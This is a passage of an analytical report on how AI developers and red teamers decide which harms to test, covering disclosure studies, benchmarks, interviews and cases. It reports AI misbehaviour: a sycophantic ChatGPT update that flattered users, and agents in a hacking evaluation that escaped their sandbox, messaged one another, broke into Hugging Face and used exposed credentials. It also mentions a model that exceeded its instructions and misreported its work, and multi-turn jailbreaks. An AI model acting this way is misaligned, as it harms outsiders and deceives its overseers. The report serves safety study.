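| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 164 |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

Developers covered sensitive content, such as hate speech, violence and offensive images, more consistently than anything else. We would expect this if they feared bad publicity, and some of the people Reuel and colleagues interviewed made that connection. But 83% of the reports had nothing about privacy, even though privacy failures can bring fines and lawsuits.

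Outsiders also concentrated on sensitive content, which accounts for 51% of their assessments, although they have no product to protect. An assessment here means one source's verdict on one model and one subject. A single leaderboard can add dozens of these, so the figure is a rough guide to effort. Still, the shared preference suggests that ease of measurement, as well as reputation, influences the choice of subject.

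Labour is the hardest subject for outsiders to assess. It covers the pay and working conditions of the people who label training data and review disturbing material, and outsiders can't learn what a company paid its moderators by prompting its model. Only 15 of the 186 reports (8%) mentioned labour, and no outside source assessed it.

Environmental impacts are different because developers used to report them. Their reports averaged about 1.7 for environmental detail in 2022, compared with 0.2 in the first nine months of 2025. The mix of developers changed in those years, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Most of the decline came after the third quarter of 2023. Companies evidently knew how to report these impacts, so a lack of methods can't explain the decline. Reporting on bias declined too. Meta described its bias tests well for its early Llama models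 but only vaguely for the latest release in the sample.

The average level of detail on sensitive content fell from about 1.1 in 2022, when the averages cover only 17 models, to 0.8 in 2025. We might expect it to have grown if brand concerns had pushed environmental costs out of these reports. Attention may have moved to catastrophic risks instead, and differences between companies slightly support this. Google averaged 1.30 across the seven subjects and Meta 1.18, while OpenAI averaged 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51, although the last two publish some of the most extensive tests for weapons and autonomy. But Google and Meta are also older and larger, and xAI averaged 0.

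The study covers only societal risks, so it can't show whether catastrophic risks displaced them. Reuel and colleagues looked at joint evaluations with METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, but excluded them because they dealt with other subjects, such as biosecurity. They also left out the products that deployers build and broader effects such as inequality. They scored how fully developers described their tests, not how good the tests were, so a company could get a 3 for clearly describing a poor test.

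### What public benchmarks ask

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compares six benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies listed in the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. Five of the six appear in the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft or Google. The researchers added the sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, to see whether a newer benchmark covered more. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label each of the 194,955 questions with the risks it tests. The model's labels had agreed well with experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions.

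On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested for hallucination (false statements presented as fact), 31.2% for unreliable performance and 17.2% for discriminatory bias. These shares overlap because a question could have several labels. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research.

More than four-fifths of the questions labelled as hallucination come from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Prandi and colleagues count a wrong answer to a chemistry question, for example, as a hallucination. Developers publish MMLU scores to show how much their models know, so the high hallucination share mostly reflects an interest in demonstrating ability, which helps to sell models but has little to do with fear of lawsuits.

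Some of the labels look wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of difficult questions written by experts, yet Gemini labelled 1,852 of its 2,500 questions as tests of whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully. It also gave 1,852 questions the hallucination label. Most expert questions can't show whether a model has harmful intentions. Mistakes like this make coverage look higher than it is, so they give little reason to doubt the zeros.

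Prandi and colleagues write that the attention to hallucination, bias and unreliability "crowds out the evaluation of other critical risk factors". Their count shows that six question sets omit those factors, but not that testing for some risks displaced testing for others. A computer can run all of MMLU, and nothing in the study suggests that doing so takes time from a specialist who would otherwise have tested for self-replication.

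The choice of those six matters more than the labels. Prandi and colleagues' survey of developers' documents lists a SecureBio test that OpenAI and Anthropic used, but the final six don't include it. They also left out the confidential evaluations that companies arrange with groups such as METR and Apollo Research. They acknowledge this and reply that private tests are not part of any standard system of public accountability. That is a fair complaint about disclosure, but the tests still happened. A year later, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra had 51 pages on alignment and monitoring. In any case, quiz questions would be a poor way to test whether a model can evade oversight.

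### What a different selection finds

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer collection, the Systemic Risk Index, which sorts 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks into the Code's four main risks. The researchers reworded the items and placed them in simulated workplaces to stop models from passing by recognising familiar questions, then tested 18 models.

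| Risk | Questions on the ability itself in the six older benchmarks | Scored tests in the Index |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 | 2 |
| Cyberattacks | 31 | 3 |
| Manipulation | 642 | 11 |
| Loss of control (evading oversight, self-replication, AI research) | 0 | 1 |

The two columns count different things, since each test in the Index contains many items. The Index also has a few diagnostic tests that don't affect the scores.

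The Index is new, but the benchmarks it uses for weapons requests (HarmBench) and cybercrime (AgentHarm) both date from 2024. Prandi and colleagues even cite HarmBench. Suitable public tests for weapons and cybercrime therefore already existed, and part of the gap Prandi and colleagues found came from the benchmarks they selected.

Loss of control remains the weakest area. The Index has one test for it, a multiple-choice questionnaire about whether the model wants power or survival, or would side with other AI systems against the people running it. The test doesn't measure whether the model could copy itself or get past a monitor. The Index isn't a complete inventory of public tests, because Emmerson and colleagues chose the benchmarks they thought gave the clearest evidence for each risk.

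One of the Index's manipulation tests, DarkBench, covers harms that could benefit a developer. It checks whether a model promotes its developer's products, flatters users or steers them into staying longer. The Index scores models out of 100, with higher scores for safer behaviour, and its stricter setting counts only the worst reply to each item. On that setting, Anthropic's models scored 46 on DarkBench, OpenAI's 38 and Google's 16. On HarmBench's direct requests for chemical or biological harm, all three companies' models scored above 94.

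This contrast fits the prediction that large developers do more about catastrophic misuse than about slow harm to users. But the tests aren't equally hard. Google's models scored only 25 on SOSBench, which contains requests for more specific help with weapons. A developer may also have trained its models on requests like those in HarmBench, which has been public since 2024. The scores measure how models behave, so we can't infer from them how many hours anyone spent testing.

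Emmerson and colleagues also asked 21 people about the dashboard. Twenty agreed that they understood what a score represents, but only ten agreed that they understood what it does not. A public rating can therefore give false assurance even when its makers list its limits.

### What companies publish as research

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It classes 1,178 of them as work on safety or reliability. Within that group, the companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, most of it before release. Universities had far more influence in research on ethics and bias.

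In a separate search, the researchers looked for keywords linked to eight high-risk areas in the titles and abstracts of all the papers, and credited each institution according to its share of the authors. By this measure, 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers (4%) and 217 of the universities' 3,578 (6%) covered at least one of the areas. These are shares of all generative AI research, not just of the 1,178 safety papers. Many of the matching papers were not about safety, including 82% of those on finance.

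The gap between 4% and 6% is small for institutions with such different incentives. Universities don't sell chatbots, so fear of losing customers can't explain their low share. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies hold nearly all the records of how people use deployed AI, which makes this research difficult for anyone else.

The counts for individual areas within those totals differ much more. The last column below, calculated from those counts, shows how many papers the companies would have published in each area if they had covered it as often as the universities did.

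| Area | Companies' papers | Number at the universities' rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 24 | 12 |
| Medicine | 9 | 23 |
| Finance | 9 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 23 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 6 |
| Influence on behaviour | 6 | 7 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 7 |
| Copyright | 2 | 1 |

The companies published twice as much on accuracy as they would have at the universities' rate, and less than half as much on medicine and misinformation. Customers notice invented facts and broken code, but misinformation can harm people who have never used the product. So business concerns may well influence which deployment problems companies study, though they study few of these problems overall.

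The profit motive alone still can't explain why the numbers are so small. If companies studied whatever might cost them money, we would expect more than two papers on copyright in five years. None of the papers from either group covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, faced lawsuits claiming that its bots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

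Strauss and colleagues suggest two causes. One is commercial pressure, which discourages companies from publicising faults in their products. The other is the view that the danger comes from the model itself, which directs attention to alignment. They trace this view to philosophers and researchers concerned with human extinction. If the second cause matters more, concern about catastrophe has drawn more attention away from everyday harms than commercial pressure has. The paper counts can't show which matters more, because either would lead to many papers on models before release and few on products in use.

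Keyword searches can miss relevant papers. A paper about whether chatbots get facts right would be left out of the accuracy count if its title and abstract used none of the chosen phrases. The researchers also excluded system cards, where developers report much of their testing. Companies may also publish less for competitive reasons, which Strauss and colleagues suggest could explain a steep fall in Google DeepMind's papers between 2023 and 2024.

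Only four papers in the database dealt with moderation and filtering, but a company can rely on a safeguard without publishing research on it. Anthropic, for example, relies on filters to stop its models from helping with biological weapons.

### Risks in model cards and harms in the news

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) studied a broader group of developers in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. They downloaded 461,181 model cards, the descriptions that people post with their models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 cards had a section on risks, and 52,983 of those sections were unfilled templates. About 2% of all the cards named any risk.

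These cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks. The researchers compared these with 967 risks from the MIT Risk Repository, which combines lists from research and industry, and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile mainly from news reports. GPT-4o sorted the mentions and the incidents into the repository's categories. In the researchers' check, its choices matched the repository's own labels 83% of the time.

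| Kind of risk | Model cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Most of the remaining mentions in model cards concerned discrimination and toxicity (44%) or the model's own failures and limitations (37%). These categories also made up about half of the recorded incidents, so developers were discussing problems that do occur. AIs pursuing their own goals appeared in very few cards or incidents.

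Business losses probably explain little of this pattern. Hobbyists and students with no customers to lose can post models on Hugging Face, and a company worried about lawsuits would surely mention privacy more than 3% of the time. Habit is a likelier influence. Of the risk sections in model cards, 96% were exact copies of another, so one popular warning could add thousands of mentions. People who write model cards also know more about a model's technical limits than about what strangers will do with it.

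The gap in malicious use is the most relevant to red teaming. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of the incidents. In one, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. Victims like these often have no connection with the developer, so developers would neglect them if the economic argument is right. Rao and colleagues instead suggest that the gap exists because this kind of harm depends on human behaviour, which is hard to foresee. Researchers also gave malicious use a smaller share than its share of incidents, but the gap was much smaller than for developers.

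However, incident counts would be a poor basis for a test plan. Like user complaints, they miss attacks that haven't happened and unequal refunds that nobody has noticed. They are more likely to include leaks, wrong advice and offensive replies, the three risks that would cost the retailer most in the earlier invented example. A company that planned its tests entirely from the news could end up ranking risks much as it would by business impact, even if it wanted to protect the public.

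The cards date from July 2024 and the incidents from January 2025, so neither provides much evidence about the agents companies now deploy.

### Why the counts conflict

Benchmarks show what public tests can measure, while reports and papers show what companies choose to publish. Neither is a record of the testing companies do, and for some harms the three differ widely.

These counts can make tests for help with biological weapons look rarer than they are. OpenAI ran several such tests on GPT-5, which came out in the same month as *Bench-2-CoP*. But Prandi and colleagues found only 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons combined. Reuel and colleagues excluded evaluations of biosecurity, and none of the eight areas that Strauss and colleagues searched for is about weapons.

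Companies may test for copyright problems more than they publish about them, since fear of lawsuits could encourage testing and discourage publication. A developer that measures how often its model reproduces novels creates evidence that novelists could use in a lawsuit. Strauss and colleagues make a similar point about companies' logs, which can reveal liabilities "no firm wants to advertise". The two papers on copyright are therefore compatible with either thorough private testing or none. Microsoft sells customers a scan for copyrighted text, so at least one company treats the problem as routine engineering, which seldom leads to a research paper.

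Accuracy results are easier to publish because good ones attract customers. This suggests a better version of the profit explanation, in which companies publicise results that help sales and keep quiet about those that might help a plaintiff or a critic. That would explain why MMLU is prominent, why there are relatively many papers on accuracy and few on copyright, and why environmental reporting has declined.

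But this version is almost too flexible, since it can explain any missing result as self-protection. Privacy is a harder test for it. Business customers care about data security, so a developer whose models rarely leak personal data would have good reason to publish the results, yet most developers publish none. Reuel and colleagues attribute part of that gap to a lack of reliable methods. If they are right, developers should report more on privacy as the methods improve. If reporting doesn't increase, self-protection becomes the more plausible explanation.

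The choice of what to count can also create a false contrast. One benchmark, BBQ, supplies about 96% of the questions on bias that Prandi and colleagues found. Without it, they might have concluded that the field neglects bias. Question counts are also a poor measure of effort, since a computer can run all 58,492 of BBQ's questions unattended. None of the four studies measured hours or money, so none can show that work on one harm took resources from another.

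The evidence of omission is strongest for developers' work on societal impacts, because Reuel and colleagues searched the documents where developers would normally report such work and where some of them used to. The low counts for catastrophic risks mostly reflect which sources the researchers chose. No comparable count exists for ordinary deployers. A retailer that rents a model publishes no research and seldom appears in a benchmark or a model card, so someone would have to see its test plans to find out what it neglects.

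## What practitioners and companies say decides the scope

Test plans rarely record why a harm was left out, but the people who run the tests may know. Reuel and colleagues scored developers' reports, then interviewed ten people who build or evaluate AI models in September and October 2025 to help explain the scores. One interviewee, who designs models at an American company, said evaluations often run only if they help a product win customers, "directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

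Another interviewee said companies pay so much attention to toxicity, meaning abusive or hateful text, because they worry about their reputations. Toxicity already has a place "in the corporate risk management model", the interviewee said, while bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to reputation. The same ranking follows from the economic argument. But this interviewee works at a university and was describing companies from outside.

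These interviews were about tests of social impact by any method. Three other groups of researchers asked specifically about red teaming. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed people in China about their daily work. Singh and colleagues did nearly all their interviews between August and December 2023. They also observed public events at a hacker convention, at a test of election misinformation and in a historic Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, spoke to people who make or reuse collections of hostile prompts.

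| Study | People interviewed | Working in industry | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuel and colleagues | 10 | 5 | Why developers test and report some social impacts more than others |
| Ren and colleagues | 17 | 10 | Red teaming inside organisations |
| Singh and colleagues | 26 | 9, and 2 more with both government and industry roles | Who red teams, how, and for whom |
| Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | 22 | 3 | Where sets of hostile prompts come from |

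None of these samples is random. The researchers recruited interviewees through professional contacts, social media and lists of published datasets, so the interviews can show that a motive exists but not how common it is.

### Sales, reputation and politics

Company employees interviewed by Reuel and colleagues gave several reasons for the gaps in testing, some of them not commercial. One start-up employee said that people know more about measuring sensitive content, and called the other social impacts "fairly nebulous and hard to measure". Another said that designing a new way to evaluate them takes a lot of time. A public institute would face both problems, since neither depends on having a brand to protect.

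The model designer who spoke of business metrics also said that bias gets reasonable consideration but isn't a priority, and that the company downplays it "given the current political climate". If a company ranks bias by how much trouble it could cause with politicians or the press, the ranking can change after an election. There would be no reason for that change if the company ranked bias by public harm, since a customer who gets a smaller refund loses the same amount of money regardless of the election.

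"Downplay" could refer to what the company tests or only to what it publishes. Other remarks are ambiguous in the same way. An employee of a Canadian company said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. That helps explain why environmental reporting declined, but a company that keeps its energy figures private may still measure them.

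The interview method is a reason for some caution. The researchers showed interviewees charts of the gaps before asking what had caused them, and their questions gave examples of possible barriers, including legal risk and harm to a company's reputation. Some interviewees may have mentioned reputation because the interviewer had just suggested it. One of the researchers picked quotations to put the numerical results in context, and the paper doesn't say how many of the ten interviewees agreed with each point.

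Even taken at face value, the remark about business metrics is evidence that companies skip some tests, not that other tests crowd them out. A company that skips a bias test because no customer has asked for one may save the money rather than spend it on another test. None of the interviewees quoted described giving up one test for another.

### When a finding threatens the launch

Some of the red teamers who spoke to Ren and colleagues described pressure to go easy on the system they were testing. Eleven participants said red teaming often started once the software was finished, and four described work that began just before release. Fixing a serious flaw that late can be expensive and delay the launch.

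A contractor who tested a weather-prediction system said the team got in through a back door, paused the sensors connected to the AI and produced false reports of disasters. The team had made the reports entertaining, and the leaders at first thought they might attract traffic on social media. Later the leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop attacking. They wanted the "blue team", the engineers who defend the system, to win. Those engineers couldn't repair the flaw because it lay in the system's basic design.

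A false or missing storm warning could endanger people who have never dealt with the company, so the test that managers halted mattered to the public. We have only the contractor's account, and the managers may have had a good reason to object to attacks that switched off sensors. But the weakness was also a security hole, which a business-impact threat model would normally rank near the top. If the managers wanted to avoid expensive changes, as Ren and colleagues infer, they left the company exposed as well as the public. Such a conflict between testing and finishing the product could suppress findings about any kind of harm.

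Another contractor said that pressure built from the start of a different test, and that by the fifth day the boss had hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. The same contractor described a government project in which six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers. Such a small, junior team would struggle to insist on an unwelcome finding, no matter who had written its brief.

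An engineer at an online shopping company said "we prioritize shareholder interests", because violations are common in the industry and regulators are unlikely to single out one firm. Her company aimed to be the second-least compliant, since the safest company would have to give its customers a worse experience. She thought that market leaders such as Microsoft and Baidu could take security more seriously, while companies trying to catch up cared about avoiding mistakes and keeping their users. This fits the economic argument, under which the richest companies should test more, but she was judging Microsoft and Baidu from outside.

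Red teamers gave vague and varied answers when the interviewers asked whom they were trying to protect. One mentioned teenagers' mental health, and another people who easily believe what they read. A third, who tests a virtual fitting room for clothes and make-up, said "only consumers" of the company's platform. A team that thinks only of its users has little reason to look for harm to anyone else, even if no manager has forbidden it.

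Other companies considered a wider range of harms. An engineer on an AI therapy product said that when a user helping with the tests showed signs of distress, the team offered to meet in person and arranged for a counsellor to follow up. A product manager in school education wanted red teamers to look for misleading material as well as plainly harmful content. Both companies would probably lose customers if their products hurt vulnerable people, so they had a commercial reason to test for these harms as well as concern for users.

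### Word lists and legal checklists

A tester at a large Chinese social media platform had one of the narrowest jobs described in the interviews. The platform uses AI to write comments under people's posts. Four colleagues divided a list of forbidden keywords among themselves, and each checked whether the AI would use the words in their share. They met to coordinate, but discussed only the keywords and had no broader goal.

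Ren and colleagues connect such lists to regulation, although the practice could easily pass for brand protection. A risk-management expert they interviewed had tested a chatbot built by the Chinese government, writing prompts to see whether it would repeat any of four to five thousand sensitive terms. Government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion online had compiled the list. The test was as narrow as the platform's, even though the government had no customers to lose.

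Companies still have a business reason to follow such a list, because ignoring it could bring a penalty. In that sense the keywords belong with liability harm. But if the regulator had listed dangerous instructions or unequal treatment, the same fear of penalties would have led the platform to look for those. So what the tester looks for depends on the state's priorities as well as the company's.

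Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed a doctoral student in Spain who also worked from legal requirements. The student wanted to assess models against the EU's AI Act, set out 22 categories of risk before testing began, and ran sessions in Spanish and Basque. This case shows that legal requirements can lead to a plan much broader than a list of forbidden words, although it was academic research and doesn't show how a company would respond to the same law.

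### What gets measured first

A responsible AI worker whom Singh and colleagues call Paras comes closest to describing crowding out. His company also enlisted him in red teaming. He said that one bad reply is seldom enough to change a company's policy. After a red teamer finds something odd, colleagues look for more examples, check whether they form a pattern and label them. This work is slow, and it has to be done before anyone can say how serious the problem is or whether a fix has worked. So when a company chooses to measure one thing first, he said, "you will be delaying measurements of other things and their mitigation".

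Suppose the retailer's red team finds that its agent sometimes insults customers and may also give smaller refunds to people who write in a second language. If the same two analysts must study both problems and start with the insults, any unequal refunds will continue in the meantime. The delay might last a month, or until the retailer replaces the agent. Crowding out could therefore happen after the red team has finished testing, and a list of the harms it tested for would not reveal it.

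Paras was making a general point about priorities and did not say that his company put brand harms first. Any order of work would delay something, even one that a regulator imposed. These delays depend on a shortage of people or time, which other interviewees did mention. Jasmine, an AI safety practitioner, said that her team does full red teaming only for major releases, because doing it for every change would be expensive and would slow down experiments.

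Paras also gave a reason to think that fear of bad publicity increases the total amount of testing. He said developers don't want people to find faults in the first week after a launch, and Singh and colleagues report that this worry drives a lot of the investment in testing before release. Without it, the retailer might not employ its analysts. The two remarks are compatible, since a company can fund a red team because it fears embarrassment and then choose which findings to follow up first for the same reason.

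Commercial priorities can also lead testers to look for serious harms. Paras said that if someone paid a billion dollars for a medical AI system, he would worry less about swear words than about wrong advice, and would bring in medical experts to check for it. Similarly, a machine-learning scientist told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that before choosing prompts, he asks what the application is for, such as whether it is an insurance company's system or a customer-service agent. A deployer that thinks carefully about its own business may therefore test for more serious harms than one that runs a general scan for offensive language.

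However, under either approach, the deployer doesn't learn what the developer has covered. Jasmine trains models but doesn't deploy them, and customers can fine-tune them on data she never sees. She said that the people who know how to reduce harm are far upstream of the people with the power to do it.

Contracts can also keep a company from learning about a harm, even one it would not have ranked low. Outside red teamers usually sign confidentiality agreements, and some told Singh and colleagues that they had not reported a safety problem even to the client, because they feared the agreement would then prevent them from speaking or writing about it later. Companies also rarely told these contractors what they had done with the findings.

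Most of this testimony dates from late 2023, when few developers had a frontier safety framework. It is better evidence of how shortages and contracts affect testing in general than of what the largest developers prioritize now.

### Harms that come with the data

Interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues give some reason to doubt that business motives are the main cause of narrow testing. If they were, we would expect people with nothing to sell to test more broadly. Fifteen of the 22 participants were doctoral students, and all had backgrounds in computer science. Twelve had created their own collections of hostile prompts, while ten had reused other people's.

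Those who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm. One chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which made the results easy to compare. Another used BeaverTails, which sorts malicious questions into 14 categories, and found that many of the harmful actions it treated as different were the same action reworded. A doctoral student in South Korea took a definition of toxicity from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, the dataset that grew out of Meta's brief on hate speech, insults and profanity. The student's test therefore included Meta's choice of harms, even though the student had no stake in Meta's reputation.

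Participants also used their own judgment to decide what to test. One chose mostly requests for illegal advice, which seemed the "most important and most straightforward", and gave less weight to fake news about celebrities. Another deleted 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because their labels didn't match his understanding of the law. A company that feared lawsuits from publishers would have had more reason to correct the labels and keep the prompts.

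Lack of expertise can also produce gaps. One participant pointed out that it takes a professional to judge an answer about making poison gas, yet none of the 22 had worked with anyone outside computer science on red teaming. Nineteen tested only single messages. But one participant who studied longer conversations had found that a model may refuse to explain how to build a bomb when asked directly, then give detailed instructions if the user hides the purpose over several turns.

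So habit, convenience and training can produce narrow tests even without business motives. Such motives may still play a role at companies, but the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues provides little evidence about this, because only three of the 16 people they invited from industry agreed to take part. The habits may also spread to companies through free testing tools such as garak, which include researchers' published sets of harmful questions.

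### What companies tell investors and surveys

Annual reports are a poor guide to the motives of companies that won't give interviews. American securities rules require listed companies to describe the main factors that make their shares a risky investment. A retailer that uses an AI agent might mention lawsuits, leaks and lost customers, but it would have no reason to mention that the agent could help a poisoner unless the poisoning could also hurt the retailer. A count of such warnings will therefore show a business focus even if every company counted also tests for public harms.

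We can learn more from a company's warning to investors when we can compare it with the company's test plan. Suppose the retailer warns that biased decisions by its agent could lead to lawsuits, but has never tested the agent for bias. The retailer already regards bias as a business risk, so ranking risks by business impact can't by itself explain why it didn't test for bias. A lack of staff or good methods would be a more likely cause.

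Surveys that ask managers which AI risks they are working to reduce have a different weakness in that they don't measure how much work is being done. A manager could truthfully name a risk after a year of testing or after adding a paragraph to the staff handbook. Business and public harms also overlap in these answers, as they do in test plans.

### Who is missing from the interviews

Very little of this testimony comes from people who test for catastrophic risk. Reuel and colleagues asked only about social impacts. Ren and colleagues interviewed people working in areas such as online shopping, fashion, schooling, geology and therapy, more than half of whom had been red teaming for less than a year. Singh and colleagues discuss weapons but draw mainly on published work, such as an exercise in which the research organisation RAND had teams plan a simulated biological attack with and without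 a language model.

The remark about business metrics therefore doesn't describe all testing at frontier developers. The person who made it also said that places like OpenAI and Anthropic evaluate sensitive content very intensively. Their system cards also describe extensive work on weapons and autonomy. Only their own staff could say whether they would have done even more work on weapons without the work on offensive content, and none of the people quoted describes choosing between the two.

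None of the four studies reports how a company divided its money or hours between kinds of harm. The closest the interviews come is about the government project, which had six red teamers and seventeen engineers, but those numbers compare attackers with defenders. Interviewers could learn more by asking a team to go through its last test plan and explain which tests were proposed, which were dropped and who decided. Confidentiality makes that difficult, especially at the companies where the answer would matter most.

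## Cases in which testing missed or caught a harm

Companies don't publish the tests they rejected, but accidents and cancelled launches sometimes reveal how they made a testing decision. A single case can show that something is possible, such as good user ratings outweighing a tester's doubts, but not how often it happens. Three of the four cases below concern OpenAI, and the fourth is the Air Canada chatbot.

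| Case | Who chose the tests | What they missed or caught | Who bore the harm | Commercial motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI | Missed: the model flattered users and encouraged rash decisions | ChatGPT users | Plausible, since OpenAI relied on users' approval |
| Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | OpenAI | Missed: models broke out of a cybersecurity test | Hugging Face and other outsiders | Supposed |
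| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Caught: the model exceeded its instructions and misreported its work | No users, because OpenAI cancelled the release | OpenAI accepted a delay, perhaps partly for business reasons |
| Air Canada's chatbot, November 2022 | Unknown | Missed: false advice about a refund | A customer, then the airline | Supposed |

### A ChatGPT update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT praised hunger to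 a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and personality, and experienced staff chatted with it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers about subjects such as suicide and health. It used tests for deception and false statements more to track progress than to block a release. Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test to compare their ratings and habits with those of other users.

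None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch review. The company reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new kinds of product. It expected this update to be fairly subtle, so red teamers probably never examined it.

Some of the staff who chatted with the model said it felt slightly off. But the automated results looked good, and the users in the A/B test liked the update. OpenAI launched it because of those users' reactions, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

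Users' approval was a poor check on this fault. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and the A/B test also measured such ratings. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its advice is good. A small trial can also miss rare but serious effects. If the update badly affected one user in 100,000, that would be 5,000 people out of 500 million, but a trial with 10,000 users would have only about a one-in-ten chance of including any of them.

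Approval has commercial value, since people who like a chatbot are more likely to keep using it. But OpenAI also treats approval as a sign that the model is helping people, and its account doesn't mention revenue or competitors. The decision fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory better than a simple profit explanation, because OpenAI relied on measurements of user approval over a few people's impressions of the model's character.

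The tests that could block a launch concentrated on misuse and omitted sycophancy, but there is no sign that tests for brand harm displaced a test for it. A good business-impact threat model might have included sycophancy, given how much the update embarrassed the company. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch review. It also said it would block launches over problems such as deception or personality, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good.

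### A cybersecurity test that harmed outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The company wanted to know how good its models were at hacking, one of the severe risks in its framework, and what safeguards they would need before release. To measure the upper limit of their ability, it ran the test without the classifiers that block high-risk cyber activity in its products. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026).

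The models worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service. They found unknown flaws in that service, reached the internet and looked for the answers to the test. Agents working on separate tasks left one another messages and shared what they had discovered. They broke into Hugging Face, which they inferred might hold the answers, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also used exposed login details for four accounts on other services.

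Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's security alert came three days later, and it took another day to connect the two events.

The containment failed even though OpenAI had tested the sandbox. The company had built the sandbox to keep the models' actions from affecting the outside world, so its threat model included that danger. But OpenAI underestimated how long the agents would persist with tasks they couldn't solve. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident.

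OpenAI's threat model covered too few of the places where harm could begin. The company protected its released products with special instructions, classifiers and monitoring, but did not use all of these safeguards in internal tests. In a later experiment, ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

Safeguards that make a model refuse to hack would have defeated the purpose of the test, which was to measure how well it could hack. That doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't use monitors that read the model's reasoning and alert staff during this evaluation, since they can raise an alarm without changing how the model approaches the task. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work. It estimates that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted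 the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The version available in July may not have done as well.

Staff had also seen warning signs. In late May, one team noticed an agent using the improvised message board and forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, and the tests resumed. The leaders of that response didn't know how significant the messages were. If they had been looking for autonomy risk as well as ordinary security faults, they would have had reason to ask why agents on separate tasks were communicating.

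The incident was therefore mainly a failure of containment, but the narrow threat model helps explain why OpenAI had so little in place to catch the agents once they got out. The test was part of OpenAI's work on catastrophic risk, so a threat model that covers public harm has to include the harm such testing can cause.

Most of the damage fell on outsiders, as the economic argument predicts, but OpenAI's published accounts contain no evidence that it left the monitors off to save money or time. A commercial motive is plausible because the remedies slowed its research. OpenAI tightened its controls "at the cost of research velocity", and in late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. But these later delays don't prove that anyone had considered the monitors earlier and rejected them. A simple mistake can produce a similar failure. At Irregular, an outside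 company that tests models for OpenAI, a misconfigured environment also let models reach the public internet.

OpenAI eventually bore part of the loss too. Fortune (2026) reported that it paused training of new models for two weeks, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the release of GPT-6 Astra had slipped by some weeks. Hugging Face could trace the damage because it had a security team and records of the intrusion, which a retailer's customers would not have.

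### A release that OpenAI cancelled

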